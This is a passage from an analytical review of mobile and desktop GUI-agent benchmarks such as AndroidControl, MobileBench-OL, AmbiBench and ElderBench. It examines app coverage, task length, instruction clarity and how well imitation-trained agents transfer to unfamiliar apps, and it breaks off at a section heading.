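Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the screen descriptions, which come from accessibility data. The spelled-out results support this only in part. If an element is missing from the agent's input, a more detailed instruction doesn't bring it back, yet the trained agent gets 85.0% of spelled-out steps right in third-party apps. Missing elements can therefore explain failures on at most 15% of those steps, while the agent fails on 41% when it has only the request. (Li and colleagues discarded steps whose target was absent from the tree altogether, so neither test includes the worst cases.)

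Vague labels could still lower accuracy, because an agent given only a request has to infer from the labels where each button leads, and a spelled-out step removes most of that work. Li and colleagues interpret the results this way, and the results don't rule it out. But accessibility data can't explain everything in the table. When Gemini 1.5 Pro received five examples in its prompt, its accuracy on spelled-out steps fell from 52.8% to 37.7% in Google's apps and rose from 42.9% to 52.0% in third-party apps. The screen descriptions didn't change, so something about the examples reversed the gap.

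Familiarity from pre-training may also explain the gap. GPT-4 had no training on AndroidControl and still did much better in Google's apps. Google publishes step-by-step help for these apps (PixelHelp consists of such pages), and language models were presumably trained on a lot of it. Having already learned the route through the Settings app, for example, would help a model most when it is given only the request, which is where the gap is widest. However, the best-documented apps probably also have the clearest interfaces, and AndroidControl offers no way to separate the two effects.

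Training widens PaLM 2S's gap between Google's apps and third-party apps from 11 points to 24. Part of the reason must be that many third-party apps in the test set are absent from the training set. At least 631 of the 1,543 test episodes (41%) use apps unseen in training. If these are all third-party and Google's apps are all in the training set, about half of the third-party steps come from unseen apps. The best agent scored 12 points lower on unseen apps than on the in-domain test, so unseen apps would account for about 6 of the 24 points. Even if every third-party app had been unseen, that would explain only about half of the gap.

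### Agents that work from screenshots

AndroidControl's agent received only text. *PriMobiBench* (2026) reports that most phone agents now rely mainly on screenshots. Li and colleagues expected the general trends they found to hold for models that take images, and later work gives some indirect support for this.

*D-GARA* (2025) compares the same agents with and without exact element positions from the accessibility data behind the screen. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 80.3% with the positions and 45.3% without them. The success rate of AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, fell only from 59.9% to 56.6%. Good accessibility data therefore helps a general model that can't locate buttons precisely in an image much more than it helps a specialized one.

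*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), which compared agents on English and Chinese apps, gives mixed evidence on whether accessibility data is the main obstacle in unfamiliar apps. T3A, which reads only the accessibility tree, scored 48.7% on English single-app tasks and 38.0% on Chinese ones. MobileAgentV2, which uses screenshots and text recognition, did about equally well on both (43.3% and 44.0%), as expected if accessibility data were the main obstacle. But its older relative MobileAgent also works from screenshots, and its score fell from 38.7% to 24.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents do worse on Chinese apps because the underlying models are weaker in Chinese and because the apps have more intricate layouts, animations, advertisements and pop-ups.

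Models don't always do better on English apps than on Chinese ones. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), leading models score about 59–60% on Chinese apps and only 39–41% on English ones. A score on one group of apps is a poor guide to performance on the other.

An app's interface probably affects how well any agent performs. *ProBench* (2025) reports better results on system and productivity apps than on social and lifestyle apps, where people might ask for a friend's latest message or the arrival time of a meal. Social and lifestyle apps refresh their content often, hide information behind unlabelled icons and folding cards, and show advertisements that cover parts of the screen. Agents that work from screenshots face these problems too.

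Agents' success rates also differ between apps that do the same job. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tests 13 agents on the same user goals in 52 apps. Among file managers, the agents' average success rate ranged from about a third in the worst app to more than half in the best. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between categories, because people use different file managers for much the same things.

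### Which apps the interactive benchmarks use

Benchmarks that run on a live phone cover far fewer apps than AndroidControl's 833. AndroidLab, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses nine apps that work offline. In *A3*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) object that this excludes news, shopping, email and music. They also criticize AndroidWorld's reliance on F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, because these apps often look quite different from mainstream ones. A3 instead covers 20 widely used third-party apps.

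| Benchmark | Apps | Tasks | Kind of app |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidLab | 9 | 138 | Offline apps with preloaded data |
| AndroidWorld | 20 | 116 templates | Mostly open-source apps from F-Droid |
| A3 | 20 | 201 | Popular third-party apps |
| SPA-Bench | 68 | 340 | System and third-party apps, 39 English and 29 Chinese |

These counts depend on which apps researchers include. Chai and colleagues count 15 "general" apps in AndroidWorld and 5 in AndroidLab because they exclude apps such as Settings and Clock. Of SPA-Bench's 68 apps, 58 are third-party.

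Datasets cover few apps partly because many popular apps require an account. Someone has to create each account, keep it logged in and stop the app from blocking it. SPA-Bench saves snapshots of an emulated phone with the accounts already logged in. However, *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) reports that SPA-Bench can't support apps that require a login, so the snapshots may not work for every app.

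After each run, the tester has to undo what the agent did. A snapshot restores the phone but not the data on a company's servers. If an agent subscribes to a channel, for example, the subscription remains after the reset, and Chen and colleagues had to undo such changes by hand. Wu and colleagues had an agent do this instead. They gave it 255 detailed reset tasks, such as turning off a display mode that an earlier task had turned on, and more than 90% of the resets succeeded. Some actions, such as a daily sign-in, can't be undone, so the checker for that task also accepts a screen that reads "Signed in today".

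App content also changes. The cheapest hotel room in Beijing today may be gone tomorrow, and a fixed date in an instruction eventually passes. A3 generates new dates for each run, while AndroidLab avoids the problem by fixing the phone's clock, location and stored data.

Finally, the benchmark needs a reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded. Scripts can't access much of the data in commercial apps, so the checker has to judge from the screen. Chai and colleagues note that a badly timed pop-up can hide the evidence. They also tried language models as judges, which were correct on 80–86% of 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues found that Android's standard tool for reading the screen sometimes fails when a playback bar is moving, because it waits for the screen to stop changing.

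An app is therefore easiest to include if it works offline, needs no account, shows no ads and stores its data somewhere accessible. Few of the apps people use most meet these conditions.

### Common and less common apps

Wu and colleagues ran MobileBench-OL on real phones despite these drawbacks, with 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps. Two of its five parts allow a direct comparison between popular and less common apps. One has 310 tasks in 12 apps, the most popular in each of 12 categories. The other, called the long tail, has 340 tasks in 68 less common apps from the same categories. The remaining 430 tasks test long sequences, exploration and interruptions.

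| Agent | 12 popular apps | 68 less common apps | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 41.8% | 19.2 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.8% | 32.9% | 13.8 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 33.5% | 12.9 |
| M3A | 40.7% | 25.9% | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 25.9% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 30.3% | 22.4% | 8.0 |
| T3A | 21.6% | 8.2% | 13.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.0 |
| CogAgent-9B | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.7 |
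| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 2.6% | 0.0% | 2.6 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0 |

These are success rates on whole tasks. All 12 agents do worse in the less common apps, although the weakest complete so few tasks in popular apps that their rates can barely fall. Among the seven that complete at least a fifth of the tasks in popular apps, the success rate falls by an average of 12.5 percentage points.

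Longer tasks don't explain the lower scores in less common apps. The average task takes a person 5.6 steps in the popular apps and 5.4 in the others. UI-TARS-1.5's score falls from 65.3% in popular apps to 46.2% in less common ones on tasks of fewer than eight steps, and from 53.5% to 27.5% on tasks of 8 to 19 steps. If both groups had the same proportion of short tasks as the popular apps, its overall drop would be about 22 points instead of 19. The popular apps also cover 28 kinds of function and the less common ones only 11, which should, if anything, make the popular set harder. When people re-marked UI-TARS-1.5's attempts, it scored 63.5% and 44.1%, still a gap of about 19 points.

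This comparison gives better evidence than AndroidControl on whether poor accessibility data explains the gap. T3A, which reads only text, loses 62% of its successes in the less common apps. UI-TARS-1.5, which reads screenshots, loses 32%, and Mobile-Agent-V2 loses 28%. Poor accessibility data may well explain T3A's larger loss, but screenshot-based agents still have a substantial gap without relying on that data. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliar app structures. In their example, finding a product and opening its reviews takes similar steps in two shopping apps, but the screens look very different.

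This result does not involve Google's apps, so the gap in AndroidControl is probably part of a wider difference between well-known apps and the rest. But the 12 popular apps are a small sample, and one unusually easy or difficult app with 20 to 30 tasks could shift the comparison by a point or two.

### Transfer across versions, platforms and apps

*TransBench* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a narrower skill, finding the right element on a screen. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction describing one element, and answers correctly if it gives a point inside that element. The benchmark has 1,459 screenshots from 81 apps in 15 categories, with old and new Android versions, iPhone versions and websites.

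| Model | Old Android version | New Android version | iPhone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| UGround | 86.9% | 87.7% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| OS-Atlas | 84.5% | 84.6% | 79.6% | 74.8% |
| Aria-UI | 81.0% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 66.9% |
| CogAgent | 76.0% | 75.7% | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| SeeClick | 46.9% | 46.4% | 43.6% | 15.4% |

App updates changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.4 points, even though about three quarters of the screens had changed significantly. In a closer look at 20 pairs of screenshots, only 30% of the elements were unchanged. Lu and colleagues take newer models' slightly better results on the new versions as a sign that the versions differ substantially, but differences this small are weak evidence for that. Moving from phone to website lowered accuracy much more, by about 10 points even for the best model.

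Training carried over well to other platforms and apps. Lu and colleagues trained Aria-UI on 5,000 examples from old Android versions, and its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.4% on the new versions, from 77.6% to 82.6% on iPhone and from 66.9% to 73.6% on the web. It also improved on buttons that didn't exist in the old versions. In another experiment, they trained it on 18 apps and tested it on 63 others. Accuracy rose almost as much in unfamiliar categories of app as in familiar ones.

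These results agree with AndroidControl's results for spelled-out instructions. When the instruction identifies the element, an agent trained on some apps can work in others. TransBench favours transfer, though, because 72% of its screenshots show types of page that most apps have, such as a home page or user profile. Its agents also don't have to decide which element a task requires. In AndroidControl, the gap opens up when agents have to make that decision.

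### Three desktop apps

Narrow coverage is sometimes deliberate. GUI-360°, a desktop dataset by Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers only Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Its requests come from search queries, forums and the programs' help pages, so it probably reflects real demand for these three programs better than most phone datasets do for their apps. An automated agent carried out the tasks, producing 13,750 successful recordings for training and 3,439 for testing.

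Training on the same three programs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in finding the right element from 35.8% to 82.3%, and its accuracy in predicting the next action from a screenshot from 17.5% to 50.1%. This is the relevant test for a company that wants an assistant for office documents, and episodes from 800 phone apps would be of little use to it. A dataset with few apps can also cover each one in more depth, with tasks that range from bold text to formulas, charts and slide transitions.

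The same holds on phones. Xu and colleagues trained six open models on 726 recordings from AndroidLab's own apps. The average success rate rose from 4.6% to 21.5% for the text-only models and from 1.9% to 13.3% for the models that take images. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) cites a similar result from AndroidWorld-Generalization, where an agent performed better in a new app after practicing in it. Narrow data can be useful to a developer who knows which apps an agent will serve, as long as nobody presents the score as a measure of general phone or computer use.

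GUI-360° also shows that the value of accessibility data depends on the agent. GPT-4.1 predicted 2.8% of actions correctly from screenshots alone and 39.2% when it also had a list of the elements on the screen. The trained Qwen model did worse with the list, predicting 25.8% of actions correctly, compared with 50.1% without it.

Even as a test of office work, the dataset has gaps. Its recordings start from 66 prepared documents, so most test tasks probably begin in a document that also appears in training. The test contains only tasks that the automated agent completed, 26% of those it attempted, which favours tasks that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could already do. Mu and colleagues also removed every request that involved a second program, 12–16% of the candidates for each application, so the dataset has no task that copies an Excel table into a PowerPoint slide.

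## Short and fully specified instructions

A dataset's instructions can be simple because the tasks take few steps, because every detail is supplied, or because the wording is clearer than what people actually say. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a phone benchmark that includes unclear requests, uses a McDonald's order as an example. A typical dataset instruction would be to order a Filet-O-Fish meal in the McDonald's app, with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. A hungry person might say "get me one of those fish burgers". That takes about as many taps, but leaves out the drink and the ice and doesn't use the name on the menu. A complaint that the phone is too quiet takes only a step or two to fix, but it doesn't mention any action.

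### Few steps

The average task takes 12.8 steps in AMEX, 6.5 in Android in the Wild and 5.5 in AndroidControl. Chai and colleagues argue that if a dataset's average is below seven, most of its instructions are simpler than real tasks. They say, for example, that people often filter or sort search results, which adds steps.

This is plausible, but the AMEX paper gives no data on how long real tasks are, and its instructions came from annotators and a GPT model rather than users. Task lengths also vary widely around the average. Most AndroidControl tasks take between 1 and 13 steps, so some are as long as AMEX's average.

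Task lengths differ between datasets partly because of how people recorded the tasks. AMEX's annotators usually found an app by browsing the phone's app library, while those for Android in the Wild tended to search for it. In AndroidControl, opening an app can be a single action. The same McDonald's order could therefore take a different number of steps in each dataset. The number also depends on the route, since one search may replace ten taps through menus.

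Longer tasks do give an agent more chances to fail, which Li and colleagues call the "weakest link effect". By the rough conversion from step accuracy (p) to task success, an agent completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Step accuracy | 5.5 steps (AndroidControl) | 6.5 steps (Android in the Wild) | 12.8 steps (AMEX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.5% | 16% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 56% | 50% | 26% |
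| 95% | 75% | 72% | 52% |
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 88% |

For an agent with 95% step accuracy, the task success rate is 23 percentage points lower at AMEX's average task length than at AndroidControl's. Average length is only a rough guide to the success rate, though. If half of a dataset's tasks take one step and half take ten, the average is 5.5 steps, but an agent with 71.5% step accuracy would complete 37% of them, compared with 16% if every task took 5.5 steps.

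Li and colleagues' best agent got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step tasks, although step accuracy was 64–71%. PaLM 2L, a general model not trained on the dataset, never completed a task of more than five steps.

The drop from five steps to six is steeper than pⁿ predicts. At 64–71% accuracy, one more step should have lowered the share from 21.3% to about 14–15%. Li and colleagues don't report the number of episodes of each length, so chance may explain part of the difference. Steps also vary in difficulty. The agent chose to end finished tasks only 39% of the time. If the count of fully correct episodes includes this final step, as step accuracy does, only about 39% of episodes could be fully correct, even with every other step correct.

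Newer agents show the opposite pattern. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Bench-v2*, introduced a static benchmark with more than 12,000 instructions in 49 popular apps. A later version, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAN-Bench*, adds results for more agents. Its simple tasks average 5.62 steps and its complex tasks 8.21. An agent succeeds if it matches every recorded action:

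| Agent | Simple: step accuracy | Simple: success | Simple: pⁿ | Complex: step accuracy | Complex: success | Complex: pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with AppAgent | 57.6% | 18.5% | 5% | 50.6% | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 64.2% | 32.0% | 8% | 63.5% | 24.0% | 2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 72.2% | 39.0% | 16% | 77.5% | 38.5% | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.2% | 39.0% | 22% | 77.1% | 39.0% | 12% |

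Here, n in pⁿ is the average task length in each group. All four agents succeed far more often than pⁿ predicts, probably because their errors cluster in particular tasks. The two strongest agents do about equally well on simple and complex tasks, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how difficult these tasks are for them.

However, a static benchmark always returns the agent to the recorded path. On live phones, where mistakes carry over, task length seems to matter more. In MobileBench-OL's popular apps, UI-TARS-1.5's success rate was about 12 points lower on tasks of 8 to 19 steps than on shorter ones. Even this drop is smaller than under pⁿ, which would give about 29 points if the two groups averaged 5 and 12 steps.

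AMEX's longer tasks are useful for testing whether agents can carry out many steps in a row, but averaging 12.8 steps instead of 6.5 doesn't make them twice as hard or more typical of real use.

### Every detail supplied

AndroidControl's annotators had to write instructions detailed enough to leave no ambiguity. They also had to name the app unless it was obvious, as with Google's Clock or Settings. One instruction is to open Amazon, search for a particular brand of basmati rice, and add 5 kg to the cart. Li and colleagues chose these rules so they could test agents that have no memory of the user and receive only one message.

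When an instruction names the app, the assistant doesn't have to choose one, as it may have to in everyday use. For example, someone with three shopping apps might ask for 5 kg of rice without saying which app to use or which brand to buy.

In other respects, Li and colleagues tried to keep the requests natural. They left typos and grammatical errors in the dataset because people often make them. During the last four months of data collection, annotators also played the parts of 20 invented people with their own jobs, hobbies and weekend plans.

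Even a complete request leaves the agent to work out the steps. In AndroidControl's tests on tasks like those in the training data, the best agent's step accuracy was 71.5% with the request alone and 86.6% with step descriptions. If the success rate on an n-step task is pⁿ, where p is step accuracy, describing the steps would raise the agent's success rate on five-step tasks from 19% to 49%.

The descriptions help most with actions that people rarely mention. Someone might ask an agent to download a file, for example, but wouldn't tell it to wait for the download. These figures show how often the agent chose the right type of action, averaged over all the test sets:

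| Correct action | Request only | Step described |
|---|---|---|
| Open an app | 93% | 99% |
| Tap | 88% | 93% |
| Scroll | 71% | 90% |
| Wait | 69% | 76% |
| Go back | 65% | 94% |
| End the task | 39% | 68% |

Ending the task remains difficult even though the description for that step is simply "terminate".

The 15-point gain in step accuracy measures the value of a ready-made plan. It doesn't show what happens when a request leaves out something the user cares about, because both versions of the test identify the same task.

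### Missing details

AmbiBench has 240 tasks in 25 apps, 18 of them third-party. In 108 of the tasks, the agent needs to ask the user for information. Sun and colleagues began with a list of everything the user wants, then wrote instructions at four levels of clarity:

| Level | McDonald's request | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | The full order, with directions through the app's menus | How to carry out each direction |
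| Standard | The full order, without directions | The route through the app |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" | The route, the drink and the ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal" | The route and everything about the order |

Sun and colleagues chose missing options that differ from the app's defaults, so an agent can't succeed by accepting the defaults. If McDonald's normally includes a regular Coke, for example, the user wants a Coke Zero. This cleanly tests whether the agent asks, but it probably exaggerates how often an agent would fail by not asking. Apps presumably choose many of their defaults because most people want them.

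GPT-5 simulates the user and has the full list of requirements. It answers relevant questions only in Incomplete and Ambiguous tasks. If the agent asks about something that isn't on the list, the simulated user has no preference. If the agent asks whether to tap a button, or asks anything in a task that already has all the details, the simulated user tells it to decide for itself.

Suppose an agent receives the Incomplete order. It lists the available drinks and asks which one the user wants, then asks whether to tap the confirm button. It never asks about ice, and it orders the right meal and drink. It receives four scores:

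- Requirement coverage is 67%, because the order meets two of the three requirements.
- Task success is 0, because the ice is wrong.
- Dialogue compliance is 50%, because one of the two questions was about operating the app.
- Information gain is 50%, because the agent learned one of the two missing details.

Agents also lose dialogue compliance for repeating a question, asking for irrelevant information, or asking the user to choose without listing the options. Across all 240 tasks, the agents' average scores were:

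| Agent | Can ask questions | Requirement coverage | Task success | Dialogue compliance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy (GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash) | Yes | 48.7% | 40.4% | 73.7% | 17.7% |
| AutoGLM | No | 48.3% | 35.4% | – | – |
| Fairy (GPT-4o and UI-TARS-7B) | Yes | 31.6% | 29.2% | 68.6% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-7B | Yes | 24.6% | 21.7% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgentV2 (GPT-4o) | No | 33.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
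| AppAgent (GPT-4o) | No | 27.9% | 10.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 17.6% | 10.0% | 88.9% | 2.4% |

AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the Detailed tasks but none of the Ambiguous ones. The stronger version of Fairy completed 26.2% of the Incomplete tasks. However, the ability to ask questions is not enough, since the best agent obtained less than a fifth of the missing information and Qwen3-VL-8B almost never asked a useful question.

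Sun and colleagues also reran the Incomplete tasks that Fairy had completed, this time with questions disabled. Fairy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and it met only 23.8% of the requirements. The drop was this large partly because the test included only tasks Fairy had already completed, and the app's defaults were always wrong. In ordinary use, an agent that never asks questions would sometimes guess correctly.

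Mobile-Bench-v2 also tests agents with incomplete instructions, but on recorded screens. Its ambiguous set has 100 tasks averaging 7.53 steps. Xu and colleagues wrote full instructions, then deleted details. For example, a request that specified a MacBook's model, memory, storage and colour became "I want to buy a MacBook".

Each task has at least five prepared questions and answers, linked to the screens where they matter. The agent can ask for missing information before it acts, but it can't ask what to do next or what a button does. Questions aren't scored separately, so they improve the agent's score only if the answers lead it to match more of the recorded actions. Unlike AmbiBench, this test therefore can't distinguish an agent that asks badly from one that asks well but then taps the wrong button.

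In the 2025 results, UI-TARS-72B did best on the ambiguous set, with 66.0% step accuracy and a 30% success rate. In SMAN-Bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OpenCUA-32B both completed 43% of ambiguous tasks, slightly above their 38–39% on ordinary tasks. With only 100 ambiguous tasks, this difference could be due to chance. The success rates may also be unreliable, because several changed between the two papers while the step accuracies stayed the same. For example, the success rate for Qwen-VL-Max with AppAgent went from 0% to 9%, with step accuracy at 48.5% in both papers.

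Agents did better when they were given an incomplete instruction and could ask questions than when they were given the full instruction. This was true for all 12 combinations of six models and two agent frameworks, and step accuracy was 4.7 points higher on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that details in a full instruction distract the agent on screens where they don't matter, while an agent that asks questions gets the answer when it needs it.

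The prepared answers may also contain details that the full instruction lacks. In one task, the full instruction asks for the most popular upcoming film on Douban, a Chinese review site. The answers add that the agent should look in the Movies section and that the user wants a complete summary. The comparison therefore shows that agents can benefit from receiving details one at a time, and perhaps from hints about where to look, but not that vague requests are easier.

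### The way people phrase requests

The incomplete instructions in AmbiBench and Mobile-Bench-v2 are edited versions of complete ones. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected requests from the people an agent might serve. They interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 about what they did on their phones and what they would like an agent to do for them, without showing them a list of tasks or sample instructions. The interviews produced 249 usable requests in 20 apps.

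Zhan and colleagues compared these requests with those in MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, after translating MobileWorld's into Chinese. ElderBench's requests averaged 16 characters and MobileWorld's 88. Some of this difference comes from the tasks themselves, because MobileWorld focuses on long tasks that often involve several apps. But the older adults also expressed themselves differently:

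| Type of request | Share of ElderBench | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details | 38% | A clear goal without all the necessary information |
| Indirect | 19% | "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it" |
| Clear and explicit | 18% | A direct statement of the action |
| Unclear reference | 13% | "Add this number to the blacklist" |
| Hesitation or correction | 12% | Repetition, or a change of mind partway through |

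MobileWorld had no indirect requests, unclear references or hesitations. ElderBench can't show how common these are among younger people, and people may speak differently in an interview than they would to a phone. Still, ElderBench is one of the few sources on how a group of potential users would phrase their requests.

Gemini-3-Flash did best, completing 49.8% of the tasks, but this score is weak evidence about the effect of language. The highest completion rate was 76% on the 130 tasks that ran in live apps and 31% on the other 119, which used recorded screens. The two sets cover different apps, and the recorded test accepts only routes that people had demonstrated, so its low scores may have little to do with how people phrased their requests.

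A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, direct commands and tested two agents on both versions, keeping the tasks and starting conditions the same. With the rewritten requests, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61 and Qwen3-VL-Flash's from 23 to 46. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals are 14 to 34 points and 12 to 34 points.

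| Type of request | Tasks | AutoGLM: original | AutoGLM: rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash: original | Qwen3-VL-Flash: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details | 38 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 18 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Unclear reference | 13 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Hesitation or correction | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in language causes many of the failures. However, rewriting also helped with requests that were already clear. Both agents completed 4 more of these 18 requests, a gain of 22 percentage points, compared with gains of 24 and 23 points on the rest. The comparison is rough because there were so few clear requests, but it suggests that rewriting did more than remove vague or indirect language. The new versions may have been closer to the commands in the agents' training data or included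 more information about the task.

Zhan and colleagues also examined AutoGLM's 63 failures in live apps. They attributed 36 to misunderstanding the request or trying to do something impossible, and 21 to poor planning or losing track of progress. Only two came from tapping the wrong place or producing an invalid action. In one type of failure, the agent treated a complaint about low volume as a question to answer instead of turning up the volume.

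AutoGLM completed 16 of the 38 ElderBench requests with missing details in their original form, a higher share than the 5 of 18 clear requests it completed. In AmbiBench, however, it completed no Ambiguous tasks. The likely reason is that AmbiBench has a hidden list of preferences that the agent must satisfy, while ElderBench presumably accepts more than one reasonable result. For example, an agent that orders any burger fails in AmbiBench, but it might satisfy a person who doesn't mind which burger arrives.

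### Reasons to use explicit instructions

Explicit instructions make a benchmark much easier to score. If a request specifies a Filet-O-Fish meal, a Coke Zero and no ice, a checker can compare the order with those three requirements. Many orders would be reasonable if the request were just for a burger meal, so the researchers would have to accept all of them or invent a preference for the agent to discover. Using a language model to simulate the user could also introduce errors, because it may answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

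Explicit instructions also help researchers find out why an agent failed. An agent that orders the wrong drink after a vague request may have misunderstood the user, failed to ask, or tapped the wrong button. If the request was complete, the first two are much less likely. AmbiBench includes Detailed and Standard tasks alongside the unclear ones, so a developer can check whether an agent can operate the McDonald's app before testing whether it asks about the drink.

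Some requests can't be complete from the start. Someone who asks which shops are nearby may not know what they want until they see the list. For such tasks, Sun and colleagues chose the user's eventual preference in advance and wrote only Incomplete and Ambiguous instructions. A benchmark with only complete instructions would have to leave these tasks out or turn them into different tasks.

Testing with explicit instructions can also greatly overstate how well an agent works for people who speak like ElderBench's participants. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, AutoGLM succeeded on 61% of the 100 rewritten requests, 24 points more than with the participants' own words.

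Tests with vague requests can also be unrealistic, because they can give an agent less information than it would have in real use. Zhan and colleagues cleared the search history and removed personalized content before each live test, and their agents couldn't ask questions. On someone's own phone, an agent might see that last week's McDonald's order included a Coke Zero without ice.

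## What agents learn from narrow and from varied training data

Most developers train GUI agents by imitation. The model receives an instruction, a recorded screen and the earlier actions, and training adjusts it to give the recorded next action a high probability. Two different kinds of knowledge can produce that action. An agent might learn the sequence of steps, so that on a familiar Settings screen it taps the row that people tapped in the training data. Or it might learn what interface elements do, such as that "Network & internet" leads to connection settings and that a switch beside a feature's name turns it on or off.

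An agent can find the Wi-Fi setting by following a remembered route or by knowing what labels and switches do. Both lead to the correct tap on a familiar phone. If another phone maker has put Wi-Fi under "Connections", the remembered route fails, but knowing what labels and switches do still helps. Agents presumably learn some of each, and measuring how much requires tests on new apps and tasks. The benchmark in *DigiData* (2025) supports such tests by sorting its 309 goals in 37 Android apps by whether the training data includes the app itself, only other apps in the same category, or no app in that category.

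Varied instructions don't guarantee varied actions. *OS-Genesis* (2024) compares several datasets by how much their instructions, and their individual actions, differ from one another in meaning. Human recordings had varied instructions but little variety in the actions, perhaps because people carry out many different requests in a few habitual ways.

### One screen, many instructions

A recorded episode tests each screen with a single instruction, so an agent that always taps the search bar on a shopping app's home page will pass if the instruction is to search. *XBOUND* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by giving agents many instructions for the same screen.

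One test is built from 1,536 AndroidControl test episodes. GPT-4o-mini wrote instructions for different elements on each screenshot, another model marked the matching actions, and GPT-4o-mini filtered out the bad examples, leaving 43,759 instructions. A further test keeps the action the same and changes the request. The agent receives an instruction written for the next screen and must choose the tap that leads there. For example, turning on airplane mode and setting up a hotspot might both require a tap on "Network & internet".

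The scores are averages by screen:

| Agent | Many actions on one screen | Many requests for one action |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-4B-Pro | 41.9% | 31.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 67.0% | 50.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 66.1% | 52.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 76.4% |

On a screen where five instructions require five different taps, an agent that knew only one of the taps would score 20%. These agents have clearly learned more than that, but their knowledge is uneven. OS-Atlas-4B-Pro scored below 30% on 37.3% of the screens in the first column. In the second column, agents tended to get either nearly all or very few of the requests for a given action right.

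UI-TARS-1.5 is slightly worse than its predecessors at choosing between elements on the current screen, but about 25 points better at choosing the element that leads to the right next screen. The second skill is closer to knowing how an app works. However, the instructions are machine-written, and the agents ran without the action history they normally receive. The two columns also use different rules for a correct tap, so scores can only be compared within a column.

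### From 5 to 13,604 episodes

Li and colleagues measured how imitation changes with the amount of training data. They took an existing language model, PaLM 2S, and trained it further on random samples of AndroidControl, ranging from 5 episodes to the full training set of 13,604. They then tested each version on data similar to the training data and on apps, tasks and app categories absent from training.

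The table shows step accuracy, first with only the overall request and then with a description of each step as well:

| Training episodes | Request only: in-domain | Request only: unseen apps | Request only: unseen tasks | Request only: unseen categories | Step described: in-domain | Step described: unseen apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 26.4% | 25.1% | 55.7% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 29.9% | 31.1% | 30.2% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
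| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 42.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 50.2% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 58.9% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 57.4% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

More training data helps everywhere, but it helps most on data like the training set. When the agent gets only the request, the gap between its scores on in-domain data and in unseen apps grows from 1.2 points with 5 training episodes to 12.3 with all the training data. The unseen apps don't seem to be harder, because an agent trained on 100 episodes or fewer does about equally well on both. When it gets a description of each step, it does slightly better in the unseen apps, whose screens have fewer elements on average (185 against 222).

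The gap is much smaller when the agent receives step descriptions, at 4.7 points with all the data. The main skill that transfers poorly is choosing the next step, as in the comparison of Google's apps with third-party apps.

The three unseen test sets can't show whether new apps, new tasks or new categories cause the most trouble, because many episodes must belong to more than one set. Together with the in-domain set, they add up to 2,855 episodes, but the whole test set has only 1,543.

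Part of the growing gap comes from a change in the training method. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model as it is and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many. The table uses rank 4 for up to 100 episodes and rank 64 from 1,000 upwards, but Li and colleagues also tried both ranks on the full training set:

| Rank | In-domain | Unseen apps | Gap in points |
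|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.5% | 58.7% | 6.8 |
| 64 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 12.3 |

Increasing the number of trainable weights sixteenfold raised the score by 5.3 points on familiar data but brought no gain on unseen apps. This is consistent with the extra weights storing details of particular apps and routes. It is probably the clearest sign in the experiment that an agent can improve its score without learning anything that transfers to unseen apps.

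### The projection to 150 million episodes

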